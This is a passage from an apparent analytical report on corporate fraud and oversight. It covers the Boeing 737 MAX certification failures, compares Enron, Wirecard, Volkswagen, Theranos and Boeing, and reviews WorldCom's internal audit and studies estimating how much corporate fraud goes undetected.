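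The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, had certified the MAX in March 2017. Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has admitted to one deception of the FAA, but investigators also found much confusion inside both organisations. The case is a less clear example of leaders determined to deceive than Enron, Wirecard, Volkswagen or Theranos.

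The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and severely criticized both Boeing and the FAA. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) contains a narrower statement of facts, which Boeing accepted as true.

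### What MCAS did

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their size and position changed how the aircraft handled. Its nose tended to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew turn that only test pilots fly, for certification. The FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft, so Boeing's engineers corrected the problem with software.

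An airliner has a small horizontal wing at its tail, the stabiliser, and tilting it raises or lowers the nose. MCAS automatically tilted it to lower the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even if the actual angle was normal.

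In the original design, MCAS could act only at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8 and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended the speed range down to Mach 0.2, to improve handling near a stall, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act just after take-off, when pilots have little height in which to recover.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. After a pilot corrected the stabiliser, it waited five seconds and, if the reading was still high, moved the stabiliser again. If the pilots undid only one degree of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be three degrees out of position after two rounds. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Pilots could stop it by using two switches to cut power to the stabiliser. The day before that flight, a third pilot who happened to be on the same aircraft had recognised the problem and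 told the crew to do this. The captain did not mention the switches in his maintenance report, so the next crew never heard about them.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has long delegated certification work because it has never had enough engineers to check a whole airliner. Since 2009 Boeing has chosen the employees who do this work, known as authorised representatives. They examine the company's designs and tests and decide for the FAA whether these comply with the rules. Boeing pays them, and they work under Boeing managers. Under the previous system Boeing also paid its representatives, but the FAA appointed them and they reported directly to it.

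The FAA kept the decisions on whether to certify the aircraft and how much training its pilots needed, and it chose how much of the remaining work to check itself. According to a timeline the Transportation Department's inspector general published in 2020, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing and had delegated 79 by November 2016. Roughly 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

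Delegation has advantages, since the people who designed a system usually understand it best. AI developers likewise do much of the testing of their own models. But representatives who find a fault have to report it against their employer's interests. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which representatives knew something important about the MAX and apparently did not tell the FAA, though not all of these instances broke a rule.

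### How Boeing rated the danger

A manufacturer has to assess what would happen if a system failed. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure must be:

| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Major | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | About once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

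Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and correct it within a few seconds. FAA guidance allows four seconds for the reaction. The rating let Boeing rely on one sensor and skip some of the more detailed failure analyses.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might be slower. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". One slow reaction does not prove that most pilots would be slow, but it was a good reason to run more tests. At least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the finding, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. House staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said that the rules did not require it to share those documents.

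Some representatives did raise doubts. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against the pilot on a test flight, a representative again raised the danger of false readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted the concern. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser far out of position, much as happened in both crashes.

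These employees asked the right questions, but they asked only other people at Boeing. A representative could have taken the matter to the FAA, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the one who objected in 2016 did not do so.

### The redesign and the pilots' manual

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines gave it a strong reason to play down MCAS. If the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737, Boeing would have to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Managers made it a design objective that the MAX require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours.

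In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. The employees chose this description to attract less scrutiny, though it was not false.

On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing's technical pilot Mark Forkner asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who approved his request did not know about the redesign. House staff could not establish that anyone had coordinated the redesign's approval with Forkner's request, though the timing looks suspicious.

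Teal told them that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. He had an obvious interest in appearing ignorant, but if he was telling the truth, he knew less about the system's dangers than several people below him. Boeing did not reassess what would happen if the redesigned system failed.

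### What the FAA's training group knew

One part of the FAA decided whether the MAX was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided what training pilots needed and relied on Boeing's technical pilots for information. According to the statement of facts, Boeing told this group in June 2015 that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. Boeing later disclosed the expansion of MCAS to FAA staff working on airworthiness but not to the training group. The inspector general's 2020 timeline suggests that even some airworthiness staff were unaware of the change. Flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

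| Before the Lion Air crash | Airworthiness staff | Training group |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS existed | Knew | Knew |
| MCAS could act at low speed | Some knew | Did not know |
| A test pilot had taken over ten seconds to react | No evidence that Boeing told them | No evidence that Boeing told them |

In August 2016 the training group provisionally approved Level B. On 15 November, Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS was acting at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague answered, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". A week later Forkner proposed that the group delete MCAS from its training report because the system operated outside normal flight, and he reminded the group in January 2017. The group deleted MCAS from the report and published it in July 2017 with a Level B requirement.

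Boeing has admitted that Forkner and his colleague knowingly deceived the training group. The statement of facts calls them "Boeing Employee-1" and "Boeing Employee-2". Forkner never accepted this account, and his lawyers argued that his messages concerned a malfunctioning simulator, that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. No court has convicted any individual over the MAX.

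Forkner's acquittal is hard to reconcile with Boeing's admission, but the jury had to decide only whether prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that he had committed a particular crime. Boeing was settling a case, and blaming two pilots in its admission spared more senior people. Whatever Forkner intended, the training group based its decision on a description of MCAS that was eight months out of date by the time he saw the simulator.

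### Concealment, confusion or a weak regulator

House staff accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment", and a court filing by the crash victims' families, *Victims Families Proffer* (2022), presents the events as a conspiracy to defraud the FAA. The best evidence for deliberate concealment concerns a warning light rather than MCAS. All MAX aircraft were supposed to have an alert that came on when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert was inoperative on more than 80% of them. The company decided to delay the fix until 2020, and an authorised representative consented. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. A year after discovering the fault, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

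Boeing's managers therefore withheld information about a known defect from a regulator and from customers. But the FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, and there is less evidence that senior managers tried to hide the danger of MCAS itself. Prosecutors concluded in 2021 that the deception of the training group was not widespread or "facilitated by senior management", and noted that other employees had told the airworthiness staff about the expansion. They reached this conclusion in a settlement, and no court tested it. In calculating the fine, they also assumed that someone with substantial authority had taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.

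Confusion under pressure explains more of what happened. The engineers who knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, the managers who approved the redesign and the pilots who dealt with the training group each had only some of the information. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a former naval officer who supervised work at the MAX factory, warned its general manager that production pressure was endangering safety. Pierson says he told the manager that the military would halt production in such conditions, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

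The omissions were still not innocent, because Boeing's managers had set a goal of avoiding simulator training, which gave everyone a reason not to examine MCAS too closely. That could lead the FAA to misunderstand MCAS without anyone ordering a cover-up.

The FAA was also poorly placed to notice. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The panel thought that FAA engineers would probably have asked for a closer review if they had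 known the details.

The FAA was short of staff, but its managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787 airliner. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, only after China, the European Union, Canada and others had acted. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also criticised the agency. They found that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The original approval had relied on a wrong assumption about those reaction times.

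### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new authorised representatives, and it cannot delegate the assessment of a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Company supervisors may not interfere with representatives. The Act also gave legal protection to manufacturers' employees who report safety violations.

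These rules address the MCAS failures fairly precisely, but the FAA needs enough staff to apply them. In February 2021, the inspector general found that the agency was still short of engineers and did not yet oversee Boeing's representatives thoroughly, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's structure still gave managers opportunities to retaliate against representatives.

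By then there had been another serious accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and that someone had put it back without its four bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal, so nobody knew to inspect the work. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training and supervision, and the FAA for not making the company fix recurring faults in its production.

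The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a cap it raised to 42 in October 2025. It has also returned some approvals to Boeing. The agency had taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to certify on the FAA's behalf, and that September it let the company resume issuing some of the final certificates, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This arrangement at least lets the FAA compare the aircraft that Boeing passes with those the agency inspects itself.

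### How the criminal case ended

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with the terms of a settlement for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines whose aircraft the FAA had grounded, with $500 million for the victims' families. Only $243.6 million of the total was a fine, which matched Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor.

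The door plug came off two days before that agreement was due to expire, as the families' lawyer recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal and sent the two sides back to negotiate, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

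The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required no guilty plea. Boeing admitted the facts again and agreed to pay a second fine of $243.6 million and another $444.5 million to the families. It also had to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, and hire an independent consultant to assess its progress for two years. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company, a plausible worry after Forkner's acquittal.

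O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025). He held that he could not refuse to dismiss it just because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. The families appealed, and on 31 March three Fifth Circuit judges ruled that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the 2025 deal and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the case was wise (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In April, the families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

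Boeing's directors faced only civil claims. The board had no committee devoted to aircraft safety before the crashes, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors for failing to oversee safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that the Delaware court dismissed a later suit, which tried to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the door-plug accident.

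## What the five cases show together, and what case studies cannot show

Enron, Wirecard, Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing worked in different industries under different rules. The comparison below is meant to show what their failures had in common. In it, a warning is a dated record of someone inside or outside the company raising a problem that later proved important, and exposure is the day the public began to learn of the problem.

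| Company | Check that should have caught it | Main ways of evasion | First documented warning | Exposure | Who or what exposed it | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Andersen's audit, overseen by the audit committee | Dependent checker, false evidence | 7 February 1999: Andersen tells directors the accounting is high-risk | 16 October 2001 | Falling share prices, then journalists | 2.7 |
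| Wirecard | EY's audit of the cash balances | False evidence, silenced insiders | 2015: the *Financial Times* questions the accounts | 18 June 2020 | Replies from two banks | About 5 |
| Volkswagen | American certification tests | Recognised test, false evidence | May 2006: an engineer's email about "cycle-beating" | 18 September 2015 | Road measurements, which California's regulator followed up | 9.3 |
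| Theranos | Laboratory inspections and proficiency tests | Narrowed examination, recognised test | Early 2014: Tyler Shultz complains to Holmes | 15 October 2015 | Former employees, through a newspaper | About 1.7 |
| Boeing | FAA certification | Dependent checker, narrowed examination | November 2012: a test pilot reacts too slowly in a simulator | 29 October 2018 | The first of two crashes | About 6 |

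The median delay is about five years, but it depends heavily on which warning one counts. Andersen gave its presentation on 7 February 1999, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. That was four months before Enron's directors approved Fastow's first LJM partnership, so Andersen cannot have been warning them about it. If we count from March 2000, when Enron's treasurer complained about the partnerships, Enron's delay falls to 1.6 years. Volkswagen's falls from 9.3 years to 1.3 if we count from May 2014, when the West Virginia researchers published their measurements. There may also be earlier warnings that nobody has made public. We can safely say only that more than a year passed between warning and exposure in each case.

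### Checks that shared their evidence

If a company's auditor, audit committee and regulator all depend on what its managers tell them, one convincing lie may defeat all three, even though they appear to be separate checks. This happened most clearly at Wirecard, where EY's approval depended on letters from a trustee, and so did everyone who trusted that approval. Theranos's investors were reassured by Walgreens, which had received the same misleading reports. At the FAA, both the airworthiness staff and the training group relied on Boeing's descriptions of MCAS.

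Volkswagen fits this pattern less well, because regulators had real exhaust measurements. But the car's software determined the readings, so repeating the test on rollers produced the same misleading result.

Enron only partly fits this pattern. Managers hid some things, but the auditor and the board already knew enough to object to Fastow's partnerships, and better evidence would not have fixed their failure to do so.

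### Who received the warnings

In all five cases, somebody raised a relevant problem before exposure. Volkswagen's engineers, Boeing's representatives and Theranos's laboratory staff first told people inside their own companies, who often had reasons to do nothing. The FAA apparently never heard about the test pilot's slow reaction, so it could not act on it.

Warning someone outside management was not enough either. Enron's directors and BaFin both received warnings and had the power to act, but they gave too much weight to reassurance from the company or its auditor.

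### Evidence the leaders did not control

Wirecard's managers could not make two Philippine banks confirm an account that did not exist. Holmes tried and failed to control what former employees told a reporter. Volkswagen could not control emissions measurements taken on a Californian road, and Boeing could not hide a crash. Enron is again the loosest fit. Its managers could not control share prices, but the directors learned about Fastow's earnings by asking him.

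Volkswagen's and Wirecard's excuses stopped working when someone could withhold something the company needed. Volkswagen needed a certificate for new cars, and Wirecard needed an auditor's signature. Independent evidence alone had not exposed the conduct. Volkswagen went on selling cars for 16 months after the road measurements appeared, and Wirecard survived years of critical articles.

This pattern is also less surprising than it looks, because leaders seldom publish evidence against themselves. A fraud whose leaders controlled all the evidence would probably still be secret, and so could not be in the table.

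### How WorldCom's internal auditors found the fraud

By contrast, internal auditors at WorldCom, a telecoms company, found the false entries themselves. In *Report of Investigation*, written for WorldCom's board, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) identified more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. However, they could not interview Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, or Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, and nobody from Arthur Andersen, which audited both WorldCom and Enron, would speak to them.

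The scheme the auditors uncovered was simple. WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls over their networks, and it should have deducted these "line costs" from its profit immediately. From 2001, Sullivan had staff record some of them as assets, which spread the cost over many years. If a company records $800 million of a quarter's line costs as an asset that it expects to last 20 years, it deducts only $10 million that quarter, so its reported profit is $790 million higher. Time's *Cynthia Cooper* reports that the scheme turned a loss of $662 million for 2001 into a profit of $2.4 billion.

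Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported mainly to Sullivan. Her department normally examined how well the business ran and left the accounts to Andersen. In March 2002 the head of WorldCom's wireless business complained to her that Sullivan was taking $400 million that the division had set aside for unpaid bills. Andersen supported Sullivan, but Cooper took the dispute to the audit committee and Sullivan backed down. *How Three Unlikely Sleuths Discovered Fraud at WorldCom* (Pulliam and Solomon, 2002) reports that she then had her team start auditing the accounts without asking his permission.

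In late May a finance director told the auditors that "prepaid capacity", a term they had never heard, explained a gap between two sets of capital spending figures. He referred them to David Myers, the company's controller, who tried to steer them towards other work.

Employees normally needed Sullivan's approval for full access to the accounting system. Gene Morse, one of Cooper's auditors, got around this by asking an IT manager, who was testing new software and let him try it. Morse did not explain why he wanted it. The software let him trace a figure on a spreadsheet back to the original entry and look for an invoice or other justification. His downloads slowed the company's servers, and technical staff began deleting his requests, so he worked at night. He also copied the data onto a disc in case somebody destroyed the evidence.

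On 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until the third quarter, because managers planned to "clean up" some items in a restructuring. If she had agreed, they might have written off the false assets as part of a much larger loss without anyone asking where the assets came from. She refused, and within two days told the chairman of the audit committee what her team had found. On 17 June Myers admitted to her that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. The board fired Sullivan, and on 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of costs.

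Cooper's team succeeded largely because it could search the ledger itself. Myers had refused Andersen the same access, and in July 2001 he told the employee in charge of the system's security to keep internal audit out of the area that showed head-office adjustments. The false entries were large, round sums and easy to find. Cote, in *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, writes that the internal auditors uncovered them within hours once they used the new software. Robert Pierson, an operations manager, found them in about ten minutes, but he did not know what prepaid capacity was, so he could not tell that the accounting was improper. The internal auditors had the training to recognise the problem and could take it to directors without going through Sullivan.

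Andersen, by contrast, often saw only what managers had prepared for it. For the third quarter of 2001, they gave it an altered revenue report that cut a suspicious category from $299 million to $88 million by moving the rest elsewhere. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that Andersen told the audit committee that managers had refused it access. Andersen could have threatened to withhold its opinion, but it worked around the restrictions instead.

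WorldCom's ledger was useful because managers had put false entries in it without disguising them well, but the transaction records that Wirecard gave KPMG looked genuine. Direct access to a company's records is therefore much more valuable when its leaders have not prepared them for an auditor.

Circumstances also helped Cooper. The SEC had started asking questions in March, Ebbers had resigned in April, and KPMG had just replaced Andersen. Earlier that year, some accountants had refused to record false entries, but each time someone else recorded them, and none of those who refused told the directors. The WorldCom case shows that internal auditors can expose their own chief financial officer, but we cannot tell from it how often they would succeed if management had not already been disrupted.

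### Why exposed frauds are a poor sample

The five companies are in the table because their checks failed. We cannot learn from them how often an auditor's question stops a manager from inventing a sale, or how many companies with weak checks have honest leaders. Testing whether any of the patterns predicts fraud would require comparing companies that committed fraud with similar companies that did not.

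Successful frauds are also missing. *Why the Bad Guys Of the Boardroom Emerged en Masse* (Wessel, 2002) quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who wrote that an "inventory of undiscovered embezzlement" exists at any time. Galbraith called it the "bezzle" and argued that it grows in good times, when people are trusting, and shrinks in a depression, when they examine the money more closely. If he was right, collections of famous cases will make falling markets seem unusually good at exposing fraud. The delays in the table are also probably shorter than those for fraud in general, because the longest-running schemes may not have come to light yet. Researchers have tried to estimate how much fraud remains hidden, but they need much larger samples.

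Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In December 2001, WorldCom's internal auditors received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the company's total, to head office. The division that ran the entire network had spent $2.9 billion. One auditor asked what the head-office money had bought, but Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he received. The final audit report gave the figure as $174 million, which excluded line costs and other items, according to a footnote.

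That footnote now looks like an admission, but the people who exposed the fraud six months later did not question it at the time. They were examining operations rather than accounts, and one said the department also wanted to stay out of Sullivan's territory. Cooper later told CFO magazine that she had gradually gone from curious to uncomfortable to suspicious.

Even a clear warning may be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 companies are deceiving their auditors, and all 10 produce a serious warning. If a tenth of the 990 honest companies also produce one, a regulator will receive 109 warnings, only 10 of which concern a real deception. Someone who studies only those 10 will think that anybody should have acted, but the regulator has to decide which of the 109 to investigate first. BaFin still deserves criticism, because the *Financial Times* gave it specific allegations that it could have checked.

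Finally, courts have established what leaders intended in some of these cases but not in others. Juries convicted the leaders of Enron and Theranos. No court has reached a verdict on the former chief executives of Volkswagen and Wirecard, and none has convicted anyone over the 737 MAX. Enron and Theranos therefore provide the strongest evidence about determined leaders.

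## Large studies of how corporate fraud is found and how much is missed

Economists and accounting researchers have studied samples of hundreds or thousands of companies to find out who usually uncovers fraud and how much stays hidden. Their answers depend heavily on which companies they included and how they defined fraud.

### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started from class actions in which shareholders jointly sued a company for misleading investors. American law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company is unlikely to come out without one. Of 2,171 suits from 1996 to 2004, 501 concerned American companies with at least $750 million in assets. Because many suits are frivolous, the economists removed those that judges had dismissed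 or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. They also removed a few other kinds, which left 216. Almost all of these ended in settlements without an admission of guilt, so some may have involved negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

To find out who had exposed each fraud, the researchers read about 800 news articles on each case and looked for whoever had started the events that led to its exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins. They coded every case twice, a year apart. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the moment they identified as the start of the exposure, which suggests that they usually chose correctly.

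Short sellers were harder to identify because they often prefer to stay anonymous. The economists therefore credited them with exposing a fraud whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before exposure, which raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. This is generous, since heavy short selling shows that somebody suspected trouble but not that they revealed it.

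The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 cases, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 break down as follows:

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
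| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes looking for false accounts, together exposed no more cases than employees did. Weighting each case by the fines and settlements that followed raises the media's share to 24% and lowers the auditors' to 7%.

Employees had little to gain from exposing fraud. In 82% of the cases where the press named the employee, that person said they had been fired, pushed out or given substantially different duties. Employees had more to gain in health care, because a federal law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. They exposed 41% of the cases in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors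 when someone else exposed their client's fraud.

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the auditors' share of cases rose from 6% to 24%. Several reforms took effect at about the same time, so Dyck and colleagues could not tell which one caused the increase. The employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the Act had given them legal protection against retaliation.

### Why the shares depend on the sample

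Auditors exposed 10.5% of the cases revealed by someone other than managers or directors, but only 7.4% of all 216 cases. An earlier draft of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) had put their share at 14%. The exact ranking in the table is therefore not very reliable, but the broader finding that no single group exposes most frauds is more reliable.

Other ways of selecting cases change the results much more. Companies revealed about 30% of the frauds in the class-action sample, but 71% in a sample of SEC enforcement cases. The typical company in the SEC sample was less than a tenth as large by market value, and small companies attract fewer journalists, analysts and short sellers. The class-action sample probably also understates the role of employees, because the economists credited the media whenever a reporter did not mention a source, and employees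 may have tipped off some of those reporters.

Employees play a larger role in the ACFE's newest *Occupational Fraud* report, where their tips account for roughly a quarter of detections. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that internal audit was the most common method after tips and found about 15% of the frauds, so external audits can have found no more than that. The American Genius reports that in a much older edition of the ACFE report, external audits found only 3% of cases, fewer than came to light by accident.

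But the ACFE surveys fraud examiners, mostly about thefts from employers, and the median loss was $104,000. A colleague may well notice a theft of that size, while a large company's external auditor has little reason to look for it because it would not materially change the accounts. So the low figure for external audits is weak evidence about whether auditors can catch a chief executive who falsifies the accounts.

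Like the five famous cases, all these samples leave out frauds that an auditor prevented and frauds that nobody found.

### Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment

To estimate the fraud that nobody finds, researchers need to know how likely a fraud is to be caught:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

Researchers can observe what share of companies is caught committing fraud, but not how likely a fraud is to be caught in normal times. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that likelihood from the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, all of which then needed a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to fear inheriting another Enron, and journalists and short sellers were searching the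 same companies for the next scandal. The economists counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Managers had not expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them from starting.

Suppose 90 of 1,000 former Andersen clients and 90 of 1,000 other companies are committing fraud. Intense scrutiny exposes all 90 at the former Andersen clients, while ordinary checks expose 30 at the other companies. Researchers can see only the exposed cases. If they assume that fraud was equally common in both groups and that scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, they can conclude that ordinary checks catch 30 out of 90, or a third.

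The economists made this comparison with four measures of misconduct. They published the totals and the detection rates, which together imply the number of cases in each group:

| Measure | Cases among 353 former Andersen clients | Cases among 2,404 other companies | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that auditors helped expose | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 34% |
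| Securities class actions | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 | 46 | 52% |

The rate of corrected accounts was 4.9% at other companies, about 34% of the 14.4% rate among former Andersen clients. The economists' best estimate, from pooling the first two measures, is that ordinary checks catch 33% of fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 suggests that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in any given year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

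This calculation applies a detection rate for accounting problems to a broader kind of misconduct. With the class actions' own detection rate of 47%, the estimate would be 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because a new auditor would probably find false accounts but might not find, say, a price-fixing scheme that the company had hidden from investors. Their argument is reasonable, but the choice of rate accounts for about a third of the headline figure.

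The best estimate is also less solid than its narrow range suggests. The 29% comes from only 21 cases, and moving one of them to the other group would change it to 24% or 37%. The sample of corrected accounts is much larger, but a correction need not involve fraud, and a nervous new auditor may insist on one that a calmer auditor would not have required. The same method implies that about 41% of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year, and the economists caution against calling all of this misreporting severe. In a draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) had estimated that ordinary checks caught only a quarter of frauds and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud.

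### Were Andersen's clients more fraudulent?

The economists call their 10% a lower bound because the extra scrutiny probably missed some fraud. Suppose 120 companies in each group were committing fraud, and scrutiny exposed 90 at Andersen's former clients while ordinary checks exposed 30 elsewhere. Researchers would calculate a detection rate of a third (30 out of 90), although the true rate was a quarter (30 out of 120). Auditors and regulators also became more alert everywhere after Enron, which would also make the 10% estimate too low.

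But the estimate is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If 90 of them were committing fraud and only 60 of the others were, ordinary checks caught 30 out of 60. The true detection rate would then be half, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high.

Among companies in the study's 1998 to 2000 sample, class actions eventually alleged fraud in that period at 7.0% of Andersen's clients and 8.5% of other companies. Andersen's clients were also slightly less likely to face SEC enforcement. They were somewhat more likely to have corrected their accounts (16.4% against 13.7%), but chance could explain the difference. Andersen's clients did not show significantly more misconduct after adjusting for size, debt, profitability and industry, or in a separate comparison of companies in Texas, where Andersen's Houston office had audited Enron.

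These comparisons include only misconduct that somebody caught, so they can't rule out a difference in what stayed hidden. The economists also used two formulas to check published accounts for signs of manipulation, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Andersen's clients looked no worse on either. The formulas are crude, though. One flagged 59% of Andersen's clients and 62% of other companies as likely manipulators.

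A later comparison is more persuasive. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, they should have kept getting caught more often after the extra scrutiny faded. But from 2004 to 2006, their rates of SEC enforcement and corrected accounts were close to those of other companies. They faced more class actions, but there were only 53 in total, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that the new auditors made dishonest clients behave better. Still, it seems reasonable to assume that Andersen's clients were typical, and "about a third" is a fair rough estimate of how much fraud ordinary checks caught at large American companies around 2002.

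Surveys also suggest that much fraud goes undetected, though they rely on opinion. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025), companies' known losses were just over 1% of revenue, while respondents estimated total losses at a typical company at 2.5%. Employees guessed 3%, and people in governance roles 2%.

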